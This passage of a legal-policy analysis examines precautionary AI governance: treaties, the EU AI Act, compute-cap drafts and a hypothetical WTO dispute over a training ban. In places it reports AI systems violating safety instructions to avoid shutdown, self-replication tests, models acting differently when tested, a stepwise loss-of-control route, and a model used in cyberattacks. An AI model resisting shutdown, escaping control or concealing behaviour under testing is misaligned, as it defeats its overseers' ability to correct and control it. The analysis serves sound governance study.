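The tribunal's reasoning could still be expensive for a government if the other side can prove a loss. If a foreign company built the tessolin factory and the government later closed it as a precaution, an exception like Colombia's might allow the closure but still leave the government owing compensation. To avoid this, negotiators would have to state in the treaty that governments owe no compensation for such measures.

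Precautionary measures are especially vulnerable to this kind of claim because governments are supposed to revise them as the evidence changes, and an investor may describe those revisions as inconsistent treatment. A government can reduce the risk by announcing from the start what it will review, when, and which findings would lead it to tighten or lift the restriction.

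## What AI agreements and proposals say about uncertainty, 2023 to 2026

The precautionary clauses discussed so far cover pollution, food, fisheries and modified organisms. Governments have adopted several texts on AI since 2023. Some mention that the dangers are poorly understood, but none expressly makes scientific uncertainty a ground for restricting AI. The proposals that do so come from researchers and campaigners.

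### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted a declaration at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, either through misuse or because the models do not act as people intend. It attributes these risks partly to uncertainty, since the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

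Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious harm, scientific doubt is no excuse for delay. The governments at Bletchley agreed that it was urgent to understand the risks better, and resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", but they did not adopt Principle 15's rule about delay. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. The Bletchley Declaration is not binding, and one of its main results has been a series of scientific reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Sunstein would consider research a suitable response to weak evidence of harm, but the governments chose it for a harm they had called potentially catastrophic.

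### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Article 16 requires parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must consider both actual and potential effects, including how severe and how probable those effects are. The article doesn't specify what to do when nobody can estimate the probability.

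Under Article 16(4), each party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with those values. It does not have to impose either one.

The convention has large gaps. It does not cover national defence or most research done before a system is available for use, which is when developers train new models. It also lets parties choose between applying its obligations to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures".

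The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but does not count towards the three because it is not a Council of Europe member. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026). At the end of June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

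### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law that came into force in August 2024, is closer to a precautionary rule. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual computer calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

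A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to make that case itself. This shifts part of the burden of proof, because regulators need no evidence that a particular model is dangerous before the duties apply. Developers do not need regulators' approval to release a model. If an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also restrict or withdraw a model.

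The articles on systemic risk do not mention the precautionary principle. But a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, recognises the principle for risks where the available data are too limited for a full assessment. The EU's courts might also use precaution to interpret an unclear duty strictly, as they did with gene-edited crops.

Critics who want more precaution object that the act does not directly address human extinction. Its articles do not mention extinction, but its introductory recitals list problems of human control over AI among the systemic risks, so a developer that ignored loss of control in its risk assessment would be taking a legal risk.

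### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to non-military AI and requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can report strong evidence of a danger, but it cannot recommend a restriction. The expert committee of the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, recommends which chemicals governments should control.

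The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, contains the panel's first findings. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions, but AI develops so fast that the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. This is the traditional argument for precaution, though the panel could not draw that conclusion under its mandate. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, was free to do so, and told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

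The resolution also provides for consultations between governments on "common understandings" about AI governance, though these are not treaty negotiations. The chairs of the second Global Dialogue are to lead the consultations. The Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Mila (2026), the research institute founded by one of the panel's chairs.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

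Campaigners have asked for much more. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They wanted clear, verifiable and enforced limits to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". The call leaves governments to decide where the lines should be and how much evidence would justify one.

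A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until the public strongly supported development and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

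The statement completely reverses the burden of proof. As under the World Charter for Nature, doubt counts against the activity, so the ban would stay in place while scientists remained divided. Lifting it would require "broad consensus", which is less than certainty, and a few dissenters could not prevent that consensus. But the statement names nobody to judge whether a consensus exists. The UN panel is an obvious candidate, since its job includes documenting where scientists agree and disagree.

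Gathering the evidence would be harder because researchers could not test a superintelligence without building one. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Regulators of gene drives face a similar problem with field trials.

### Draft treaties that cap training

Two published drafts turn the idea into treaty articles. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems whose development takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers of systems between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. The parties would review the 10<sup>24</sup> limit every year. A new international agency could lift that limit only on "compelling evidence" that the agency can safely build and deploy AI at or above the human level.

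The second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. It also sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so a developer could hardly break the main limit with unmonitored chips.

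The drafters chose to limit computing power because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly. North Sea ministers made a similar choice in 1987 when they singled out chemicals by properties that a laboratory could measure, such as persistence. But persistence is part of what makes a chemical dangerous, while the size of a training run is only a rough sign of what a model can do. As methods improve, a run of the same size produces a more capable model, so both drafts allow the limits to change.

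The second draft also contains the most explicit clause about uncertainty. Under Article I, parties may not permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce" it. This uncertainty is about how close the danger is, and the preamble presents the danger itself with much less doubt, expressing alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Under another article, the parties must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

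*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws. For example, training OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is half the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but five times the level at which both drafts would ban a model.

The table compares the texts on the four parts of a precautionary clause.

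| Text | Binding? | Harm that triggers it | Minimum evidence | Response | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Serious, even catastrophic, harm | Not specified | Research and cooperation; action "as appropriate" | Pro-innovation and proportionate |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Once in force | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Potential effects | Manage risks; consider a ban | Severity and probability; defence and most research excluded |
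| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Systemic risk from general-purpose models | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Developer may contest the presumption |
| UN resolution, 2025 | No | None | None | Scientific reports and annual talks | Non-military; no policy recommendations |
| Red lines call, 2025 | No | Universally unacceptable risks | Not specified | International limits by the end of 2026 | None |
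| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No | Harms up to human extinction | Not specified | Ban on development | Ends with scientific consensus and public support |
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | No | Catastrophe caused by advanced AI | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban, with regulation from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Annual review; can end on compelling evidence of safety |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, 2025 | No | Human extinction | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban, with approval required from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Exemptions for uses judged safe |

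### Does existing law already require regulation?

If international law already obliged states to act, the lack of a treaty would matter less. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it does. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI might cause human extinction, and scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
2. Where damage may be serious or irreversible, lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction.
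3. This principle is part of general international law and is not limited to the environment.
4. It obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. Under the right to life, states must protect people from grave threats even when those threats are uncertain.
6. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

**The threat.** The article emphasizes general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". That is not enough on its own, because almost no risk can be proved to be zero. WTO law does not count "theoretical uncertainty" as a risk, and EU courts reject "purely hypothetical" ones. But Druzin and colleagues also describe how the harm could happen. A system more intelligent than people might pursue a badly specified goal and resist attempts to switch it off. This explanation is a better starting point than the mere possibility of harm, though it still needs evidence.

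Extinction is plainly both serious and irreversible, so it meets the threshold of harm in Principle 15. But the measures in Principle 15 are meant "to prevent environmental degradation", so applying the principle to extinction depends on whether precaution extends to other kinds of harm.

**From the environment to AI.** Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution has always been about people. The Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns", and later rules on chemicals, modified organisms and food safety also protect health. They infer that the principle now covers dangerous technologies in general.

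This is the weakest step. The rules the article cites are mostly treaty provisions, which bind only the states that accepted them and only on the subjects they cover. Governments wrote separate clauses for chemicals, crops and food, which could even suggest that precaution does not extend to new subjects automatically. The WTO's exception for provisional food restrictions also permits action but does not require it. A footnote in the article cites a contrary view from the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who concluded in 2007 that precaution in general international law is restricted to the environment. The ICJ did not extend it further in its 2025 climate opinion. The environmental duty might cover an AI system that helped to release a pathogen or poison a river, but loss of control over AI is not in itself environmental damage.

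Druzin and colleagues have a stronger case that precaution has moved from a permission to a duty. They rely on the 2011 seabed mining opinion, which made precaution part of due diligence, and the ICJ has since taken the same view of environmental harm. They go too far in saying that developers should not sell AI until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood". That would reverse the burden of proof, which they concede lacks enough international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ refused to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach.

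**The right to life** offers a way around the environmental limit, because it protects people whatever threatens them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. It must also supervise private companies, which is essential for AI.

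The cases are less helpful than the principle. The article cites *Billy v Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. In that case, the Human Rights Committee considered whether rising seas would threaten the lives of Torres Strait Islanders within 10 to 15 years. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

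In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier, so the case was about preventing a known risk. *Tătar v Romania* (2009) is closer to precaution, because the court cited the precautionary principle when it held that Romania had failed to assess the risks of a gold mine that used cyanide. But that case was about pollution and the right to private and family life.

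China has signed the civil and political rights treaty but never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life is also customary law and so binds China anyway. China could accept that but deny that customary law includes the committee's broad reading, which is influential but not binding.

Even if all the premises hold, the resulting duty is modest. States have discretion over how they protect life, and the article deliberately leaves the form of AI regulation open. A government that required developers to assess and reduce serious risks, as the EU does, could plausibly claim to comply. The argument gives reasonable support to a duty to investigate the threat and supervise developers, but it does not show that existing law requires a halt or a cap on training. The argument has a practical advantage because human rights courts and committees already exist, and some accept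 complaints from individuals.

### The case against precaution for AI

Opponents argue that such rules regulate speculation. When California considered a bill in 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that it would make developers engage in "speculative fiction". The governor vetoed the bill. A precautionary rule does not need proof, but courts have refused to accept conjecture as a basis for one, so the objection has some legal weight. It is weaker against rules on loss of control than it was in 2024, because the UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

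The legal scholar John McGinnis argues on economic grounds that governments should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is disputed. Druzin and colleagues quote his argument at length. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of an American technology think tank, similarly warn that precaution would slow growth and social progress.

Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15 calls only for cost-effective measures, not a full cost-benefit analysis. That is correct, but requiring measures to be cost-effective doesn't settle how far a government should reduce the risk. Their better reply is that Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis relies on, makes an exception for catastrophe. He accepts "a large margin of safety" when a disaster is possible and nobody can assign it a probability.

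Sunstein wants regulators to count the dangers of precaution even when his exception applies. A halt, for example, could delay new medicines and so lead to deaths. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely could reasonably weigh them differently.

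McGinnis's advice to wait works only if warnings arrive in time and people can correct their mistakes. The UN panel's evidence dilemma gives reason to doubt that warnings will arrive in time, and nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. But this reply supports mandatory testing better than a halt, because testing costs much less and produces the knowledge that McGinnis wants to wait for. The economic objection is therefore weak against the EU's duties and much stronger against a cap on training.

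Some critics have also accused the EU of protectionism, saying it designs AI standards that favour its own firms. The EU faced the same suspicion in the hormones dispute. The Appellate Body cleared it of disguised protectionism, but it still lost the case.

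## Testing an AI agreement against the legal record

No tribunal has ruled on a trade restriction meant to protect people from advanced AI, so this section uses a hypothetical case to examine how one would fare. The rules and past rulings it cites are real, but every prediction about how a tribunal would apply them to the AI agreement is an inference.

### The agreement and the complaint

In a hypothetical agreement, twenty states ban the training of AI models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The ban lasts until a committee of their scientists accepts evidence that developers can keep such models under control. To stop developers from moving abroad to avoid the ban, the states also refuse market access to any model trained above the limit, wherever it was trained.

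Maravia, a fictional country, has not joined the agreement. A Maravian company has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It sells access to Heron online and also sells household robots that run a copy of the model. The twenty states block both. All of these countries belong to the WTO, where Maravia files a complaint. It demands the risk assessment behind the ban and proof that Heron has harmed anyone.

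The ban on training inside the twenty states keeps out no Maravian product, so the case is mainly about the refusal of market access.

### Which trade rules apply

Marceau and Trachtman explain in *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation* that the WTO's GATT, SPS and TBT agreements together define how freely governments may regulate goods.

The SPS Agreement probably does not apply. It covers protection against pests and diseases, and against additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food and feed. Heron is none of these. Maravia might argue that the agreement applies because the twenty states fear AI could help someone make a pathogen, and the panel in the modified crops case did read the agreement's list of risks broadly. But a household robot does not carry a disease the way an apple can carry fire blight.

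The twenty states therefore don't have to base a restriction on a risk assessment, but they also can't use Article 5.7, the exception that allows provisional measures when evidence is insufficient. The other agreements have no equivalent exception.

The TBT Agreement may cover the robots, because it applies to mandatory rules on the characteristics of goods and on "related" production methods. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that governments have already notified the WTO's TBT Committee of rules on AI, although WTO members have not agreed on how existing agreements apply to digital products. A training limit concerns how a developer made the model, but the twenty states could argue that training is a related production method because it determines what the robot can do. The Appellate Body left the meaning of "related" open in a 2014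 case about seal products. If a panel rejected the argument, the GATT would still apply, including the health exception that protected France's asbestos ban.

The online service probably falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under the GATS, a government must generally treat services from all WTO members alike. Its duties to open its market and to treat foreign services no worse than its own apply only in the sectors it has listed. Most governments wrote their lists in the 1990s, when nobody sold AI models, but many included computer services. Tribunals have read old terms to cover new technology. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings extended to music sold online. In 2005, in Antigua's case against American bans on online gambling, it held that a complete ban on a listed service amounts to a quota of zero.

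A state that listed computer services without limits has therefore probably promised to admit Heron, while a state that left them out has a much easier defence. The twenty states may face different results even though they signed the same AI agreement.

Digital trade agreements add a further constraint if Maravia has one with any of the twenty states. Under the USMCA, for example, a government may not demand a program's source code as a condition of sale, though a regulator may require it for a specific investigation. Negotiators in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce could not agree on source code, and da Fonseca Azevedo notes that they left it out of the 2024 text. Inspectors who want to know how much computing Heron's training used would be safer asking for records of chips and electricity use than for its training code. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are probably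 not source code, because no programmer wrote them, but no tribunal has ruled on this.

### Whether the law requires a risk assessment

Article 2.2 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* forbids rules that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective", taking into account the risks of not fulfilling it. The objectives it lists include national security and human health or safety. Relevant considerations in assessing those risks include "available scientific and technical information" and a product's intended uses.

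Because Article 2.2 does not create a separate duty to write a risk assessment, Maravia could not win simply by showing that none exists. The United States won several claims against Mexico's corn decree that way. Maravia also bears the burden of proof, and normally has to identify a less restrictive measure that is reasonably available and would achieve as much as the challenged one.

For the online service, the burden of proof is reversed. Once Maravia shows that a state has broken a GATS commitment, that state has to prove that an exception applies. Article XIV allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health. *General exceptions under the GATS* (Delimatsis and Gargne, 2020) describes these exceptions as a balance between trade and other public goals. Governments may invoke public order only against a genuine and sufficiently serious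 threat to a fundamental interest of society.

Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, expect the public morals exception to cover trade bans imposed in response to another country's abuse of AI, because panels let governments define their own moral standards. The exception for life and health is a more natural choice for a ban aimed at a model that might escape control.

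These defences usually fail. *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel, 2022) found that only two of 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in the GATT and the GATS had succeeded. The count comes from Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns against WTO limits on regulation, and it combines weak cases with strong ones. Even so, it suggests that the twenty states should not expect a panel to fill gaps in their case.

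In practice the twenty states need a risk assessment, even though no rule expressly demands one, because they can hardly prove that a ban is necessary without describing the danger it prevents. Maravia also demands proof that Heron has hurt someone. That demand should fail, because the exceptions and Article 2.2 all concern protection against risk. But the twenty states cannot be sure it will, because the corn panel criticised Mexico for failing to prove harmfulness when Mexico relied on an exception.

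### Is the evidence on AI specific enough?

Europe lost the first hormones case because it did not meet the SPS Agreement's specificity requirement. A panel applying other rules would probably still ask why and how a model like Heron might cause serious harm, how selling it would make that harm more likely, and why the danger begins at about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

**Scientific reviews** answer only the first of these questions well. The UN scientific panel's finding that AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down is evidence of a hazard from a respected source. But like the cancer agency's review of hormones, it covers a whole class of products rather than the one in dispute.

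Government test reports are more specific because they examine named models. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two leading models had success rates above 60 per cent in tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Other laboratories can repeat such tests, as they can repeat a feeding study in rats. However, the tests measure what a model can do when instructed, not how often it would do this after sale.

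**Developers' own risk reports** come closest to a legal risk assessment, because they trace how a particular model might cause harm and judge how likely that is. In February 2026 Anthropic published such a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the risk of sabotage by the model was very low but not negligible. If Heron's developer reached the same conclusion, both sides would cite it. The twenty states would point out that the hormones ruling set no minimum size for a risk, and Maravia would reply that the most specific study in the case had found the danger very small.

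The twenty states would then have to explain why they disagreed with the developer. They might show that the developer's conclusion depended on safeguards that a customer can remove, or on data it had kept secret. An AI agreement should require anyone who wants market access to hand over the relevant test results, to avoid the problem Europe had with secret studies of the hormone MGA.

**Incidents** show harm outside the laboratory, but often of a different kind from the harm seen in laboratory tests. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. This is strong evidence that people can misuse AI, but it supports controls on who may use a model more than it supports a limit on training, unless an assessment shows that training increases the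 abilities the attackers exploited.

The exact limit is the weakest part of the case, because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The twenty states would need a study comparing models of different sizes and finding that dangerous abilities tend to appear above a certain level of computing.

The states could then add a safety margin, as fisheries scientists do. Suppose tests first find a dangerous ability in models trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and each year better methods halve the computing needed to produce it. After two years, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be enough. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore give the states a two-year margin, after which they would have to lower it or explain why they had not.

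Probably none of these kinds of document would satisfy a panel on its own, and a collection of them all might fail as Mexico's database did. The twenty states would have to write an assessment that connects the evidence, explains how they weighed conflicting findings and covers models of Heron's kind. They would also have to update it. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI's functions can change quickly, so an assessment written when Heron is released might not cover the next version.

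### Harms that have never happened

Supporters of the ban may object that nobody can assess an unprecedented catastrophe, so a duty to assess it would prevent governments from acting where the stakes are highest.

Nobody can use past cases to calculate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. But WTO rulings accept a qualitative assessment, and the hormones ruling required only that harm be possible. A written account that explains how the harm could occur and admits that its probability is unknown could meet both standards.

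Engineers also assess accidents that have hardly ever happened. In 1975 an American study estimated how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt. Because there were too few accidents to count, the researchers combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The twenty states could similarly divide a loss of control into steps. A model would have to find security flaws, gain access to other computers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Scientists can test each of these abilities separately.

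The comparison with reactors has limits. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the reactor study had greatly understated its uncertainty, although engineers had long experience with valves and pumps. AI researchers have much less experience with their models, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. And no one can test the last step, in which a model that has escaped control causes mass deaths.

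A good assessment would therefore support part of the route with evidence and the rest only with argument. That should be enough to distinguish the danger from the "theoretical uncertainty" that the Appellate Body excluded. But the remaining doubt still matters, because the twenty states cannot rely on Article 5.7. A state that relied on a GATS exception would lose if the evidence on Heron did not settle whether the ban was necessary.

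### Whether a milder measure would work

Maravia would probably propose certification first. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI published by international standards bodies. The TBT Agreement encourages governments to base their rules on international standards, and presumes that rules which do so create no unnecessary obstacles to trade, as da Fonseca Azevedo explains. The twenty states could reply that the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI, and that a well-managed company might still build a model that nobody can control.

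The twenty states might also claim that their own limit is an international standard, but that would be hard to defend if they chose who could join. In 2012, in a dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused this status to a dolphin protection agreement that new countries could join only by invitation. An agreement open to any WTO member would have a better claim.

A requirement to test each model before sale is a more serious alternative. It would admit Heron if Heron passed, and it would restrict trade much less than a ban. To justify the ban, the twenty states would have to show that present tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. If testing improved enough, the ban would become hard to defend. Under the TBT Agreement, governments also may not keep a technical regulation when changed circumstances allow a less restrictive one.

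Whether testing is enough also depends on how the twenty states define their goal. Testing might keep dangerous products out of homes, but if the states also aim to discourage dangerous training anywhere, testing finished models does not achieve that, because the training has already happened. Korea benefited from having more than one goal in the dispute over fish from Fukushima.

Maravia would then ask whether closing a market discourages training. In a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that a measure may be necessary if it is likely to make a material contribution to its goal, even if the effects take years to appear. A government may show this by reasoning from evidence, without measuring the effect. The result would depend on the twenty states' share of the market. If they bought half of the world's AI services, losing their business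 would be a strong reason not to exceed the limit, but a panel might doubt that the ban achieved anything if they bought only 2 per cent.

### Whether the rule discriminates

The limit applies equally to domestic and foreign developers, which helps the twenty states. Shang and Du suggest that some AI restrictions would not count as discrimination at all, because customers may not regard a harmful product and a harmless one as alike. That argument is weak in Heron's case, since customers may see little difference between its answers and those of a smaller model.

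Maravia would look for exemptions that favour local firms. The United States lost the gambling case because it had not shown that its bans also applied to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. In 2012 it lost another case because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, which came mostly from American factories. If the AI agreement exempted large models that members' companies trained before it took effect, but not a Maravian model of the same age, a panel would probably find discrimination.

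The twenty states must also treat non-members fairly. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require turtle-safe nets. The United States had insisted on essentially its own rules and had negotiated seriously with only some of the exporters. It then agreed to accept equally effective foreign programmes and made serious efforts to negotiate with the other exporters. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

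The shrimp case is probably the best precedent for the twenty states, because the WTO accepted an import restriction that depended on conduct abroad. The states should invite Maravia to negotiate before the ban takes effect, and they should admit models from non-members that observe the limit or protect people equally well. The Montreal Protocol similarly allows trade with countries that comply without joining.

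### The likely ruling

If the twenty states had only a clause about scientific uncertainty and a collection of reports, they would probably lose the dispute over the online service wherever they had promised to open their markets. They might do better in the dispute over the robots, because Maravia would have to prove that testing achieves as much as a ban.

With a written assessment, scheduled reviews and equal treatment of outsiders, they would have a fair chance in both cases. The online service would remain the harder case because of the burden of proof, and a single badly drafted exemption could still lose it.

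A ruling might not end the dispute, because a losing state could block it by appealing. Maravia could then raise its own barriers without permission. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that WTO members have let their moratorium on e-commerce duties lapse, so Maravia might also tax online services from the twenty states if its commitments allowed this.

The two sides might also use a ruling as a starting point for a bargain. In July 2026, a panel ruled that Turkey's extra duties on Chinese electric vehicles broke the GATT (Kanth 2026, *WTO*). The WTO reported that China and Turkey asked in November for more time before members considered adopting the panel's report, because they were still looking for a solution.

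### The security exceptions

The twenty states could try to avoid these tests by calling the ban a security measure. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reproduce the security exceptions in the GATT and the GATS, which are nearly identical. A government may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations:

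- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to arms or to supplies for the military.
- The government takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A separate paragraph covers action that a government takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.

For decades, some governments maintained that each country could judge for itself whether the exception applied. A panel first ruled on this in April 2019, after Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory. The panel divided the question into four steps:

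1. The panel itself decides whether there was a war or emergency at the time (paragraphs 7.77 and 7.82).
2. The government defines its essential security interests in good faith, and must explain them in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict (paragraphs 7.131 to 7.135).
3. The measure must be at least plausible as protection for those interests (paragraph 7.138).
4. If so, the government decides whether the measure is necessary (paragraph 7.146).

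Russia won because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. But the panel held that political or economic differences are not enough to make an emergency. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state (paragraph 7.76).

Later panels used the same approach. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency that could justify stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel saw no plausible connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes.

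In December 2022, the United States lost four cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. It had argued that only it could judge its own security needs. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) reports that it also claimed in its closing statements to have acted during an emergency. The panels did not find that the United States had imposed the tariffs in time of war or emergency, Third World Network reported. The United States appealed, so the rulings never took effect.

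Shang and Du are more optimistic about this defence. They thought the unrest in Hong Kong was probably serious enough to justify a ban on exporting surveillance technology. But in December 2022, in a case about labels on goods from Hong Kong, another panel found that relations between the United States and China over Hong Kong had not reached the level of an emergency. The United States appealed that ruling as well.

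The exception fits a precautionary AI agreement badly. The twenty states could easily identify an essential security interest, since the 2019 panel counted protecting the population from external threats as one (paragraph 7.130). But they want to act before a crisis, and the exception requires one to exist already. They might argue that a race to build dangerous AI is a form of heightened tension. The argument would be more convincing if governments were threatening one another over the race than if companies were merely competing.

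The other parts of the exception offer limited help. Restrictions on selling Heron to armies might qualify as action on military supplies, but restrictions on selling a household robot would not. Panels have also had little chance to interpret these parts. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that governments have justified their measures only as responses to an emergency.

The paragraph on the UN Charter would be much stronger if the Security Council ordered states to limit AI training. The Council set a partial precedent in 2004, when it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But any of the five permanent members could veto such an order, and two of them, the United States and China, have leading AI companies.

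### Investors and domestic courts

Heron's developer could not sue under WTO rules, but it might be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty. These treaties normally protect only investments in the country being sued. In 2008 a tribunal heard claims from Canadian cattle farmers whom the United States had shut out of its market over mad cow disease. It dismissed the claims because the farmers had no investments in the United States. If Heron's developer only sells online from Maravia, a tribunal would probably reject its claim for the same reason.

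The risk is greater if the developer has built a data centre in one of the twenty states and can no longer use it for large training runs. Past cases give that state a reasonable defence. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive that had contaminated water, and lost in 2005. The tribunal gave weight to a University of California study that supported the ban, and held that a fair rule made for a public purpose is not normally expropriation unless the government has promised the investor not to make such a rule. In 2016 another tribunal ruled that Uruguay could rely on the World Health Organization's evidence when it restricted tobacco packaging.

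So one assessment by the joint scientific committee might help all twenty states defend investment cases. A government that had attracted the data centre by promising stable rules would still be vulnerable, as Colombia was after treating Eco Oro inconsistently.

Domestic courts could be a greater obstacle for some members, because a company can ask a court to annul the rule itself. Courts in the EU and the United States do not normally let companies use WTO agreements to challenge a rule, but domestic law may require just as much evidence. EU judges would check whether officials had considered all the relevant factors, as the judges did in the titanium dioxide case.

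In the United States, much would depend on the law that Congress passed to carry out the agreement. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit for benzene, a known carcinogen, because the regulator had not found that the existing limit left a significant risk. Under the leading opinion, the regulator did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Congress could avoid a similar defeat by writing the training limit into the law, so that no agency had to prove a significant risk first.

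### A member that changes its mind

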